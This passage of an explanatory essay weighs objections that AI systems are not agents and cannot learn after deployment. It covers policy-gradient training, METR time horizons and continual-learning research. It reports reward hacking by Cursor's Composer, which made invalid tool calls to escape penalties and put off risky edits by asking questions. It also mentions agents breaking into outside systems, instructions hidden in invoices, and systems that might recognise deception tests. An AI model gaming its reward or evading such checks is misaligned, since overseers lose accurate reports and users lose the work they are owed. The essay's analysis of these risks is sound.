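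Early loops did not work well on long tasks, likely because the chance of making at least one mistake grows with the number of steps. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake completes 20 steps 36% of the time and 100 steps less than 1% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes 100 steps 37% of the time. Small gains in reliability therefore make a large difference on long tasks, as does the ability to notice and correct mistakes. The loop makes correction possible because error messages enter the context, but prediction training gives a model practice at correction only through the examples people happen to have written down.

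### Training on outcomes

Agentic training gives language models practice at carrying out tasks, and developers have invested in it partly for commercial reasons. A model's attempts at the same task differ because the program running it picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Training then adjusts the weights to make the choices in the successful attempts more likely.

The simplest rule for this shift is a policy gradient that Ronald Williams published in 1992, and developers use refinements of it:

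∇J(θ) = E( R · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | cₜ) )

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and J(θ) is the average reward that a model with those weights earns. ∇ (the gradient) is the direction of change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. R is the reward for one attempt, cₜ is the context at step *t*, aₜ is what the model wrote at that step, and π(aₜ | cₜ) is the probability it gave to writing it. Σₜ sums over the steps of an attempt, and E averages over attempts. So for each step, the program works out which change in the weights would have made that choice more probable, and multiplies the change by the reward for the whole attempt.

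A small case makes this concrete. Pretend that a model has two weights, *x* and *y*. The first sets the probability *p* that the system looks a supplier up before paying. The second sets the probability *q* that it holds the invoice once the search has found no match. Each probability has the form 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so increasing *x* raises the logarithm of *p* at a rate of 1 − *p*, and likewise for *y* and *q*. The system starts with *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.5. Every invoice in the exercise is fake, and an attempt earns a reward of 1 if the system looks the supplier up and then holds the invoice. Otherwise it earns 0. (A real exercise would need genuine invoices too, or the system would learn to hold everything.)

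Suppose ten attempts turn out in exactly the expected proportions. In eight the system pays without looking, in one it looks and pays anyway, and in one it looks and holds. Only the last earns a reward. Its contribution is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for *x* and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for *y*, and the averages over the ten attempts are 0.08 and 0.05. If the program takes a step of size 10 in that direction, it adds 0.8 to *x* and 0.5 to *y*. The chance of success, *p* times *q*, more than doubles. Further rounds, again in the expected proportions, give these values:

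| Round | Looks the supplier up (*p*) | Holds the fake invoice (*q*) | Succeeds (*p* × *q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 36% | 62% | 22% |
| 2 | 70% | 79% | 55% |
| 3 | 92% | 92% | 85% |

The check examined only the final result, but the system also became more likely to look up the supplier, a step that was not rewarded on its own. No programmer had to specify that this step was good. If the check had instead counted the invoices cleared in an hour, the same rule would have made the system more likely to pay at once.

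The formula also helps answer the remark that a language model "only predicts the next word". With R set to 1 and human-written passages in place of the model's own attempts, the formula becomes ordinary prediction training, which raises the probability of each token in those passages. After agentic training, a model still computes a probability for each token at every step. But these probabilities no longer estimate what a person would write next, because training has moved them towards whatever earned a reward, so the 92% in the table is not the share of human clerks who look suppliers up.

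Agentic training undermines the reasoning behind the simulator view, which relied on the fact that a model's output has no effect on the passage it trains on. In agentic training, the output determines what enters the context next, and the reward depends on the outcome.

A defender of the role-play view can reply that the training has only selected one character, the clerk who succeeds, from the many that the base model could play. That may be a fair description, since the model starts agentic training with everything it learned from text. But if the system finds the right steps for each new invoice, the firm can expect it to behave like something that pursues the outcome.

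Someone who holds that language models don't optimise for a goal has a stronger reply, which is that the training program did the optimising. The model in the worked case ends up with two strong habits and nothing inside it that represents the reward. Similarly, a bookkeeper who learned to check suppliers because she once got a bonus for it may keep checking out of habit after the bonus ends, without thinking about the money. Whether a large model comes to represent an outcome and search for ways to reach it is a separate question, and researchers would have to examine models and their behaviour to answer it.

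Agentic training also needs a way to score results. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that progress had sped up mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, where a program can check whether an answer is correct. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such a check. A firm can easily check whether a payment matched an order, but finding out whether a new supplier was a good choice would take much longer.

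### How long a task the systems can finish

The most widely cited measure of progress on long tasks is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes estimates in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the tasks, which come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then connects the model to a scaffold and runs it six times on each task. From the results, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

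Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimates for a 50% chance of success:

| Model | Release | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizons at 80% success are much shorter. On the chart as of 21 February 2026, the 80% horizon was 37 seconds for GPT-4 and about an hour for Claude Opus 4.6. The same chart gave Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours, which METR lowered after correcting a curve-fitting mistake in March. Over three years, the 50% horizon grew more than 200-fold and the 80% horizon about 100-fold.

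The gap depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026), in a note on its modelling assumptions, gives the horizon for any success rate *p* as *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*), where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* measures the steepness. At 80% the bracket equals 1/4, so if *β* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If *β* is 0.5, it is a sixteenth, so a system that completes 16-hour tasks half the time completes one-hour tasks 80% of the time.

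A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long a system works alone. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people whose times METR uses know the task but not the project around it, as a new employee would. A thousand one-hour problems count as a thousand one-hour tasks, not one long task, because many workers could share them. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier fixes. A model with a two-hour horizon does not have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

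The estimates also change with the tasks, even when the model stays the same. METR first put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. When it replaced its task suite in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, to about three and a half hours, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% (METR, 2026).

METR has warned since May 2026 that values above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. It posted the warning on the day it added Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model than Claude Opus 4.6, to the chart. To find the point at which a model succeeds half the time, testers need tasks on both sides of it, including many that the model fails. Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks took people eight hours or longer, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. METR could not rule out that Opus 4.6's horizon was as short as 5 hours or as long as 66. The estimate was twice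 the one for GPT-5.2, which is only two months older, and Lee points out that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

On 20 November 2026 METR published a new assessment with harder tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. He doesn't give the success rate behind the working-week figure. The human times in the new suite are also mostly estimates, since few people will spend weeks on a timed task.

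The new suite includes tasks that no program can grade. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, METR asked models to design evaluations that its researchers could use, and the researchers judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal adds that Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR called "borderline above the bar" on the evaluation task, while every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. There are too few of these tasks to show how fast models are improving at them.

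Results from ordinary work are lower still. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data published by OpenAI and Google on their employees' use of AI. At an 80% success rate, by his figures as Faisal reports them, the horizon is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI after an adjustment. Extrapolations from METR's chart give values 33 and 41 times as long. Naam is arguing against forecasts of rapid progress, and his comparison depends on how he extrapolated. But OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees set them than on METR's original ones, and METR had always described its tasks as cleaner than real work. None of these figures supports returning to the objection as people made it in 2022, since nine minutes of skilled work at 80% reliability is about fifteen times what GPT-4 managed at the same success rate on METR's easier tasks.

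### Three claims in one objection

People who say language models are not agents may mean that the models take no actions, that they don't pursue an outcome over many steps, or that they have no lasting aims of their own. The evidence differs for each claim.

| What the objector means | A base model in 2022, without a scaffold | The leading systems in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It takes no actions | true | false wherever a scaffold gives it tools |
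| It doesn't pursue an outcome over many steps | true | false for many tasks of several hours with a result that a program can check; partly true where success is a matter of judgment |
| It has no lasting aims of its own | plausible, and what Janus and Shanahan and colleagues held | disputed |

The claim that AI systems take no actions is no longer reasonable. In 2026, AI agents, some of which were being tested, broke into outside organisations' computer systems. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) describes the security concerns that followed.

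Whether language models pursue outcomes depends on the kind of work. On 5 November 2026, METR published an 11-week investigation of AI research at Anthropic. According to the Indian Express, METR found that human researchers still controlled the process and that most of the speed-up came from their use of models as assistants, but it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. An objector could reasonably say that, in late 2026, people still direct most of the longest and least defined projects.

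Whether AI systems have lasting aims of their own is harder to settle, partly because philosophers disagree about what an aim is. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton 2025, updated July 2026) describes seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees, rather than giving a single definition of agency. They are representing its surroundings, having goals, estimating how valuable its options are, choosing between them, planning and monitoring itself, learning when results differ from what it expected, and doing all this without outside control. The larva of a sponge can't plan, but it swims towards the light, dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that it is a modest kind of agent, or that a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and responds to dust is one.

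On this account, the language-model systems now called agents have a fairly high degree of agency. They act, make decisions guided by goals, and form sub-goals and plans. However, Chai and Railton write that "for now" people mostly set the end goals. A passenger tells a driverless taxi where to go, and an engineer tells a coding system what to build. The system is free only to choose how to do it. Animals and people also revise their end goals, which Chai and Railton regard as part of what makes them adaptable.

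A system with assigned goals may also have goals of its own. The accountant's firm assigned her goals, and she paid its genuine invoices while stealing from it. The theft is her own aim because nobody asked for it and it persists when her instructions change. If an AI system kept steering towards the same unrequested result under many different instructions, that would be evidence of an aim of its own. Without such a pattern, a single alarming act could come from a character that one prompt happened to produce. Experiments in which models work against an employer have the same problem, since the scenario may itself suggest that role.

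Shanahan and colleagues suggest a related test for deception. In their example, a chatbot plays a dishonest car dealer. One buyer knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. To cheat them both, the dealer has to lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage. One investigator who plays both buyers in separate conversations can compare the answers and expose the lies. A similar comparison across many conversations could help distinguish a lasting aim from a passing role, although a capable system might recognise the test.

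It is also unclear what such an aim would belong to. A person who wants to survive wants her body to go on living, but Shanahan and colleagues find several things that a chatbot playing a character with a survival instinct might try to preserve, including the servers it runs on, the process that serves all its users at once, and the single conversation in progress. If "its own aims" means the aims of one conversation, they seldom last long. The weights last longer and are the same in every conversation. If training has given them a tendency to seek a high score by whatever means, that tendency can appear in thousands of otherwise unconnected conversations. Whether to call it an aim is partly a choice of words, but a firm using the system would be wise to treat it as one.

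Some people also think that nothing can have aims unless it is conscious. Shanahan and colleagues write that with a chatbot there is "no-one at home". None of Chai and Railton's seven capacities requires feeling, and on their account a system can have goals in a limited sense even if Shanahan and colleagues are right about that. Measuring what systems do can't resolve this disagreement, so the claim that AI has no aims of its own will probably still be in dispute after the other two claims have been settled.

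The accountant's fraud lasted a year, but registering a false supplier and sending an invoice each month might have taken her only a day or two in all. The best systems of 2026 can sometimes complete tasks of that length, at least in software. The row of the employee table that says she chooses and carries out a series of actions therefore now describes a similarity, though an imperfect one. A thief who succeeds only half the time is likely to be caught, and according to published estimates, systems are reliable only on much shorter tasks. The firm may still doubt that an AI system would want the money, but the system wouldn't need to want it if somebody outside the firm could give it the goal, for example by hiding instructions in an invoice.

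## The objection that models cannot learn after deployment

The accountant got better at fraud with practice, but a model that handles invoices for a thousand firms can finish the year with the same weights it had in January. Someone who doubts the comparison between models and employees can say that such a model is like a temp who is always on their first day, too new to be very useful or very dangerous. A scaffold can save notes for the model to read later, but the notes don't change its weights.

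### Patel's argument

The best-known recent version of this objection comes from Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast. In June 2025 he published an essay on why he didn't expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, to arrive soon. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help him write. He rated them five out of ten at these jobs, which should have suited them because both the input and the output were text. The bigger problem was that they didn't improve. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about his audience and his taste, but with a model he could only rewrite the instructions.

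Patel compared this to a way of teaching the saxophone. A student plays until her first mistake, and the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became.

He granted that models improve within a session. After he had rewritten a few paragraphs of a draft, the model made better suggestions for the next one, but this didn't last beyond the session. Automatically summarizing long sessions didn't solve the problem for him. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would sometimes undo an improvement he had worked out with it because the summary left out the reason for the change.

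He concluded that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person in any white-collar work. For example, an AI video editor would, after six months, understand his channel and preferences as well as a human editor would. He expected companies to release "a broken early version" long before that, because they benefit from releasing new things quickly.

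Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that people probably learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, much as in reinforcement learning. Models were worse than people at judging their own work and learned less from each attempt, but he thought these were differences of degree and that models were improving at both. He thought ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcast problems, but that nobody had yet made this easy to do. If so, Patel's difficulties were partly due to the lack of an easy-to-use product. Another commenter, who had worked on the forecast *AI 2027*, gave even odds that AI would learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up AI research.

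Some people at the AI companies were even more optimistic. According to Transformer's January 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that the problem might not be as difficult as it seems. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026.

Patel revised his view in a December 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He predicted that some company would release something called continual learning in 2026 and that this would be real progress, but that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. He compared continual learning to learning from examples in the context, which GPT-3 made famous in 2020 and which developers have been improving ever since. The new range, about 2031 to 2036, still includes his earlier date of 2032. In the same essay, reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts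 on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he also notes that companies pay for exercises that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argues that this spending is a waste if models will soon teach themselves on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't.

One might answer that companies have good reason to train models before deployment and also let them learn afterward. A firm that expects its trainees to learn a lot at work still sends them on an Excel course.

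### Why developers freeze the weights

The main technical reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new destroys what a network had already learned. Researchers first saw it in very small networks in the 1980s, and it still happens in large language models.

Suppose a model has two weights, *x* and *y*, and predicts how many days a firm waits before paying an invoice. It predicts *x* for a domestic invoice and *x* + *y* for a foreign one. Its developers first train it on domestic invoices, which the firm pays after 30 days, and it ends up with *x* = 30 and *y* = 0. Then they train it only on foreign invoices, which the firm pays after 10 days. At first, its predictions are 20 days too high. Lowering either weight reduces the error equally, so training lowers both by the same amount, to *x* = 20 and *y* = −10. The model now gets foreign invoices right, but it predicts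 20 days for domestic ones, down from the correct 30.

The values *x* = 30 and *y* = −20 would have worked for both tasks. Training on foreign invoices alone doesn't find them, because those examples don't show that domestic invoices depend on *x*. Mixing in some old domestic invoices would fix this, which is why developers often mix old data with new.

In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues published a method, elastic weight consolidation, that doesn't need the old examples during the second round of training. It adds a penalty for moving the weights that mattered most to the first task:

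L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

L_B is the ordinary training penalty on the new task, θᵢ is the current value of a weight, and θ*ᵢ is its value at the end of the first task. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the model's answers on the first task are to that weight. It is the average squared rate at which the log probability of an answer changes as the weight changes. λ sets how much the old task counts.

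In the invoice example, changing *y* does not affect domestic predictions, so its F is 0. If we assume the model's errors have a spread of one day, *x* has an F of 1. The penalty is then (λ/2)(*x* − 30)², and the total is lowest at *x* = 30 and *y* = −20, where the model gets both kinds of invoice right.

Real networks rarely have a weight as idle as *y*, because most weights matter a little to many things. The penalty also protects knowledge that should change. If the firm moves its domestic terms to 45 days and λ is 2, the total becomes (*x* − 45)² + (*x* − 30)², which is lowest at 37.5 days. That is wrong under both the old and new terms. Researchers call this the trade-off between stability and plasticity (the ability to learn new things).

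A popular workaround is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones on top. Transformer compares the extra weights to sticky notes in a cookbook. One set takes up about as much memory as a short phone video, and Google lets business customers adapt its Gemini models this way. The method suits small changes, but it is impractical for turning a model's knowledge of one subject into knowledge of a very different one.

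Besides the risk of forgetting, developers have another reason to leave the weights alone, which is that training uses computation beyond what the model needs to answer users. An article in Transformer claims that to update a model, developers must retrain it on everything it has learned plus the new material, but a reader pointed out beneath the article that they can instead keep training the existing model with some of the old data mixed in. That is still expensive for a large model. Giving each customer separate weights would also be expensive, because developers save a great deal by using one copy to answer many customers' requests together.

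If a model changed after every piece of feedback, users could also damage it. Hostile users could train it to be racist, and well-meaning ones could gradually wear away its original training. Developers test a model before release, but each later update would produce a slightly different model. The computer scientist Yejin Choi said at Davos in January 2026 that the earlier safety tests might then no longer be valid.

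Privacy is another difficulty. Suppose a developer trains its model on our firm's invoices, and a competitor uses the same model. Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training text, so the competitor might be able to get our suppliers' prices from it. If we ask the developer to delete the prices, it has no single record to remove, because training spreads information over many weights. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that recovered supposedly deleted facts by rephrasing the question or by looking at a model's internal states.

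### Updating a model from live use

Cursor's coding model, Composer, shows that these problems don't rule out frequent updates. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe an update cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor's software records how users respond to Composer's work. Cursor turns these responses, which cover billions of tokens, into rewards and computes how to adjust all the weights. It then tests the new version to make sure nothing has got significantly worse before releasing it, and can release several versions in a day.

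One reason for the hurry is that reinforcement learning works best on a model's own recent attempts. If the data came from a much older version, training would reward or punish choices that the current version no longer makes. Training on real use is also more realistic, because developers usually train coding models in simulated environments, and it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it.

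Cursor tested its updates to Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different users at the same time. The share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a reply fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Cursor, which sells the product, measured them itself and doesn't state how many users took part or how long the comparison ran. Small gains could accumulate when a company releases several versions a day, but these figures don't show whether the gains continue.

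Cursor also ran into reward hacking, where training makes a model better at earning the reward without making it better at the job. Composer calls tools, for example to read a file, and Cursor at first discarded any attempt that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward.

Suppose, for illustration, that a success scores +1, a failure scores −1, and Composer succeeds at a hard task 20% of the time. An honest attempt then scores −0.6 on average, while a broken request scores 0. Training therefore makes honest attempts less likely and anything that avoids the penalty, such as a broken request, more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken requests as failures.

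In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could not be penalized for code it didn't write. Composer began to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. This was hard to spot because a question is sometimes the right response. The number of edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because real users complain. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it improves the model by definition. Both incidents happened because the reward didn't capture that. Users' reactions or Cursor's charts revealed the problem, but users can only complain about faults they notice. A programmer soon notices a missing edit but may take much longer to notice a security hole.

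The commenter who had worked on *AI 2027* said that in that scenario, developers add a round of fine-tuning every week, and eventually every day, with a crude solution in early 2027. Cursor already updates Composer more often than that. This is a narrower achievement, because it covers one product in a field where users react within an hour, but it fits Patel's forecast of a rough early version. Cursor expects feedback to become rarer as its agents take on longer tasks, though each piece should be more informative because the user will be judging a finished result.

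### Writing experience into the weights

Many jobs give no convenient reward. For example, a supplier who receives the wrong payment sends an email with no numerical score. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study, presents a four-step method for training a model from textual feedback alone.

1. The model does its work, and the software saves a record of its actions and the replies it received.
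2. The model reads the records one at a time and writes down general lessons, which the software adds to a growing list.
3. The researchers make a frozen copy of the model and put the lessons in its context. This copy is the teacher. The original model, the student, works without the lessons, and training adjusts its weights until its probabilities match the teacher's.
4. The updated model goes back to work, and the cycle starts again.

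In step 3, Dong and colleagues measure how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ *p* · ln(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the student's probability for each possible next token and *q* is the teacher's. If the student gives "left" and "right" 50% each and the teacher gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.51. The divergence is zero when the two agree. Training reduces it, so the student comes to behave as if it had read the lessons.

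They tested this on two small text games whose rules the model had to discover by playing. In Frozen Lake, the player must cross a grid of nine squares without falling into one of two holes. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, won 7.3% of games at first. It won 23.8% with its own lessons in the context, and 31.1% without them after being trained on them. Lessons from a larger model, Qwen3-4B, helped less (22.7% after training), perhaps because they described strategies the small model couldn't carry out. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, another model improved from 7.5% to 21.4% after training on the lessons, but only to 7.8% after training on the raw records.

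Further rounds improved results on both games, and the small model's replies in Frozen Lake shrank to about 70% of their original length. The method did little harm to the model's ability to follow unrelated instructions, whereas training the student on the teacher's written answers clearly damaged it.

So experience can improve the weights without a reward. But teaching a model to win a minority of games on a nine-square board took 1,280 or 6,400 sampled games per round of training, and most people would master that board in a few tries. The privacy problem also remains, because the developer needs records of what happened at the user's end.

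Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, tried to put less into the weights. In ordinary reinforcement learning, every lesson goes into the weights, including tricks that help with only one task. Their Fast-Slow Training divides the work between the weights and a set of instructions in ordinary text, which they call "fast weights". Each cycle starts by revising the instructions. The model attempts some upcoming problems, a second model reads the attempts and proposes better wording, and the program keeps four or eight sets of instructions that do well on different problems. The weights then go through six rounds of reinforcement learning, with the attempts at each problem split equally among the sets.

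This method matched the best score of reinforcement learning alone in a third of the steps on predicting the output of computer code and on checking facts against several documents. On mathematics, reinforcement learning alone took 1.4 times as many steps as this method to reach its best score. Fitted curves also suggested that this method's scores would level off somewhat higher, at 47.4% rather than 43.0% for code, 49.2% rather than 46.4% for mathematics, and 25.0% rather than 17.3% for checking facts.

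The more relevant test gave the model three tasks in a row, with 200 training steps on each. Reinforcement learning alone handled the first task, checking facts. On the second, predicting the output of code, the model trained this way started at 18.5% and never got above 21.1%. With Fast-Slow Training, it ended that stage at 39.8%. In another test, a model trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning could then barely learn to check facts, and its score fell to about zero within 40 steps. A model that had learned mathematics by Fast-Slow Training did nearly as well on the new task as one with no earlier training. Its probabilities had also moved less from those of the original model. Tiwari and colleagues take this as a sign of less forgetting, because earlier research found that the two are linked.

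These were still training exercises. The researchers chose the tasks, their order and when to switch between them, and most of the tasks had answers that a program could check. The firm's accountant, by contrast, gets no notice when one task ends and another begins.

Other researchers have changed the design of the network. Google's Titans adds a small memory module that updates its own weights during use when it receives surprising input, while the main model stays fixed. Google's Nested Learning divides a model into layers that change at different speeds. HOPE, a model built this way, outperformed standard designs on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion weights, against an estimated trillion for Gemini 3 Pro. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that such methods were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". In his view,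 a system that learned as people do would have to gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and absorb the result without overwriting older knowledge.

### What survives later updates

O'Neill and colleagues tested the simplest kind of learning, adding one fact at a time. They invented facts, most of which contradicted what a model had already learned, such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C". They trained these into the weights of Qwen3-4B, a small model, one after another until they had added twenty, starting each time from the updated weights. They compared two kinds of training data. One repeated the same statement in two formats, and the other had 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact.

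The researchers then asked the model new questions and graded its answers in two ways. One question was whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Under lenient grading, an answer passes if it states that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C. Under strict grading, it must conclude that the vessel would melt. The difference between the two scores shows how often the model can recite a fact but not use it.

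| | Repeated statement | Varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient score minus strict score, just after training | 26–28 points | 3–4 points |
| Strict score on the first 19 facts, after the twentieth | 1% | 46% |
| The same, with a second set of invented facts | 3% | 37% |

If a firm trains its payment rules into a model by repetition, the model could recite the rule about second signatures and still approve a $9,000 invoice split in half to get around it. Training on varied examples largely solves this problem. It also helps models retain facts, but more than half of the answers about earlier facts were still wrong after only twenty updates.

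A second experiment showed that how well a model retained a fact depended more on later training than on how it first learned the fact. O'Neill and colleagues added one fact and then ten others. When they taught the ten by repetition, the strict score on the first fact was 9.0% if they had also taught it by repetition and 7.8% if they had used varied examples. When they taught the ten with varied examples, the scores were 47.8% and 44.2%. Teaching a fact with varied examples therefore did little to protect it from later training by repetition. They also tried a penalty, related to elastic weight consolidation, to reduce the overlap between successive updates. The overlap fell, but scores on questions that required using the facts rose only from 44.4% to 46.7%.

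The lost facts were not entirely gone. For the typical fact taught by repetition that the model could no longer answer any question about, the statement kept 69% of the log probability it had gained in training. About 69% of the wrong answers contained something from a fact taught later. The model seems to have kept the old facts but to answer with newer ones. O'Neill and colleagues are cautious about this because they didn't show that anyone could recover the facts from the weights.

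The updates also damaged other abilities. After twenty updates with varied examples, the average score on a small set of unrelated tests, including mathematics and general knowledge, fell from 81.0% to 62.3%.

In July, an earlier version of *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) concluded that for facts that must combine with others or survive later updates, "the reliable channel is context rather than the weights". The revised paper drops that sentence. The experiments do point that way for the methods it tested, since the model answered 77% of such questions correctly when the researchers put the forgotten facts back in its context. But the experiments used small models and facts chosen to contradict what the models knew. Training on one repeated sentence also moved the weights further than training on varied examples did, which may explain part of the difference.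 The name of a firm's new supplier wouldn't contradict anything a model knows, so a model might learn it more easily.

### Learning over a series of tasks

Patel's editors remember facts, but they also do the job better the next time. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests for this improvement with six series of problems, on subjects including software, sales forecasts, disease outbreaks and poker. In one series, a system answers 40 questions about a database whose tables have unhelpful names and whose prices are sometimes in cents and sometimes in dollars. It can make up to 15 exploratory searches per question and scores higher if it makes fewer. A system that works out the conventions early should need fewer searches later. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

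A strong model might do well without learning anything, so Asawa and colleagues run each system twice, once with its earlier experience and once starting fresh on every problem. The normalised gain is

(score with experience − score without) / (highest possible score − score without)

If a system scores 0.2 without experience and 0.4 with it, and the maximum is 1, the gain is 0.2/0.8, or 25%. Some of their results were:

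| System | Model | Gain | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history kept in the context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $39 |
| Full history kept in the context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18 |
| Notepad the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $32 |
| ACE, which maintains a "playbook" of lessons | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $63 |

The best system thus captured about a quarter of the possible improvement. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard, which covers 301 problems, puts the top gain at 24.1%, slightly lower than the paper does. Keeping the whole history worked better than more elaborate systems that maintained notes. Systems often kept wrong early conclusions despite feedback, or failed to reuse what they had found. The best system improved clearly at sales forecasting and mapping radio channels, but hardly at all on the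 disease studies, where false correlations seemed to mislead every system.

None of these systems changed its weights, so the results show only how well other methods made up for frozen weights in the first half of 2026, when these models were new. They can't show how a system like Cursor's would have done. The gain compares each system only with itself, so it doesn't measure how much a person would have improved on the same problems. Even so, a firm that hoped its assistant would settle in like a new employee would have been disappointed with any of these systems on most of the tasks.

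### Learning from users in general and from one user

Developers update the weights of some deployed models based on how people use them, as Cursor describes in its account of Composer. The claim that no deployed model learns in its weights is therefore out of date, but there is much less evidence that a model learns from each user as an employee learns from her employer.

Composer's weights change in response to what a very large number of programmers do. A correction from one of them has almost no effect, and any effect it has reaches every user. Composer may learn that programmers dislike long explanations, but it won't learn that one team avoids a certain library because of an accident last spring. Cursor writes that it is exploring ways to tailor Composer to specific organisations. A firm can already have a model fine-tuned on its own records, as Greenblatt suggested to Patel, but somebody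 has to choose the examples, run the training and check the result, none of which is needed when an employee learns from one correction.

The clearest evidence about the large assistants dates from January 2026, when Transformer reported that developers froze a frontier model's weights on release, and that when Claude seemed to remember a user, it was looking up notes in a separate database. In March, Dong and colleagues still described the usual model as a static product that gains nothing from its interactions once it is in use. By October, the *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a newer test for AI agents, treated changes to the weights and changes to the surrounding software as two ordinary ways for an agent to improve. This shows what developers can do, not that ChatGPT or Claude changes its weights for each user. Anyone who repeats the claim about the large assistants should therefore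 date it and check that it still holds. Douglas's satisfying solution would make the claim false, but neither the forgetting that O'Neill and colleagues measured nor the modest gains on Continual Learning Bench suggests that such a solution had arrived by the middle of the year.

For the firm with the dishonest accountant, the table's row on learning on the job still marks a real difference, but a smaller one than in June 2025. The accountant learned on the job that this auditor ignores invoices under $5,000. An assistant with frozen weights won't learn that the same way, though it could read the threshold in a document or find it in saved notes. If its developer updates the weights from use, as Cursor does, the assistant might learn something she couldn't. If the reward rises whenever a customer accepts a payment without a query, training across thousands of firms could favour the kinds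 of payment that auditors in general don't question, whether or not they are correct. The next update would then give that habit to the assistants at every firm at once.

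## The objection that AI has no persistent memory

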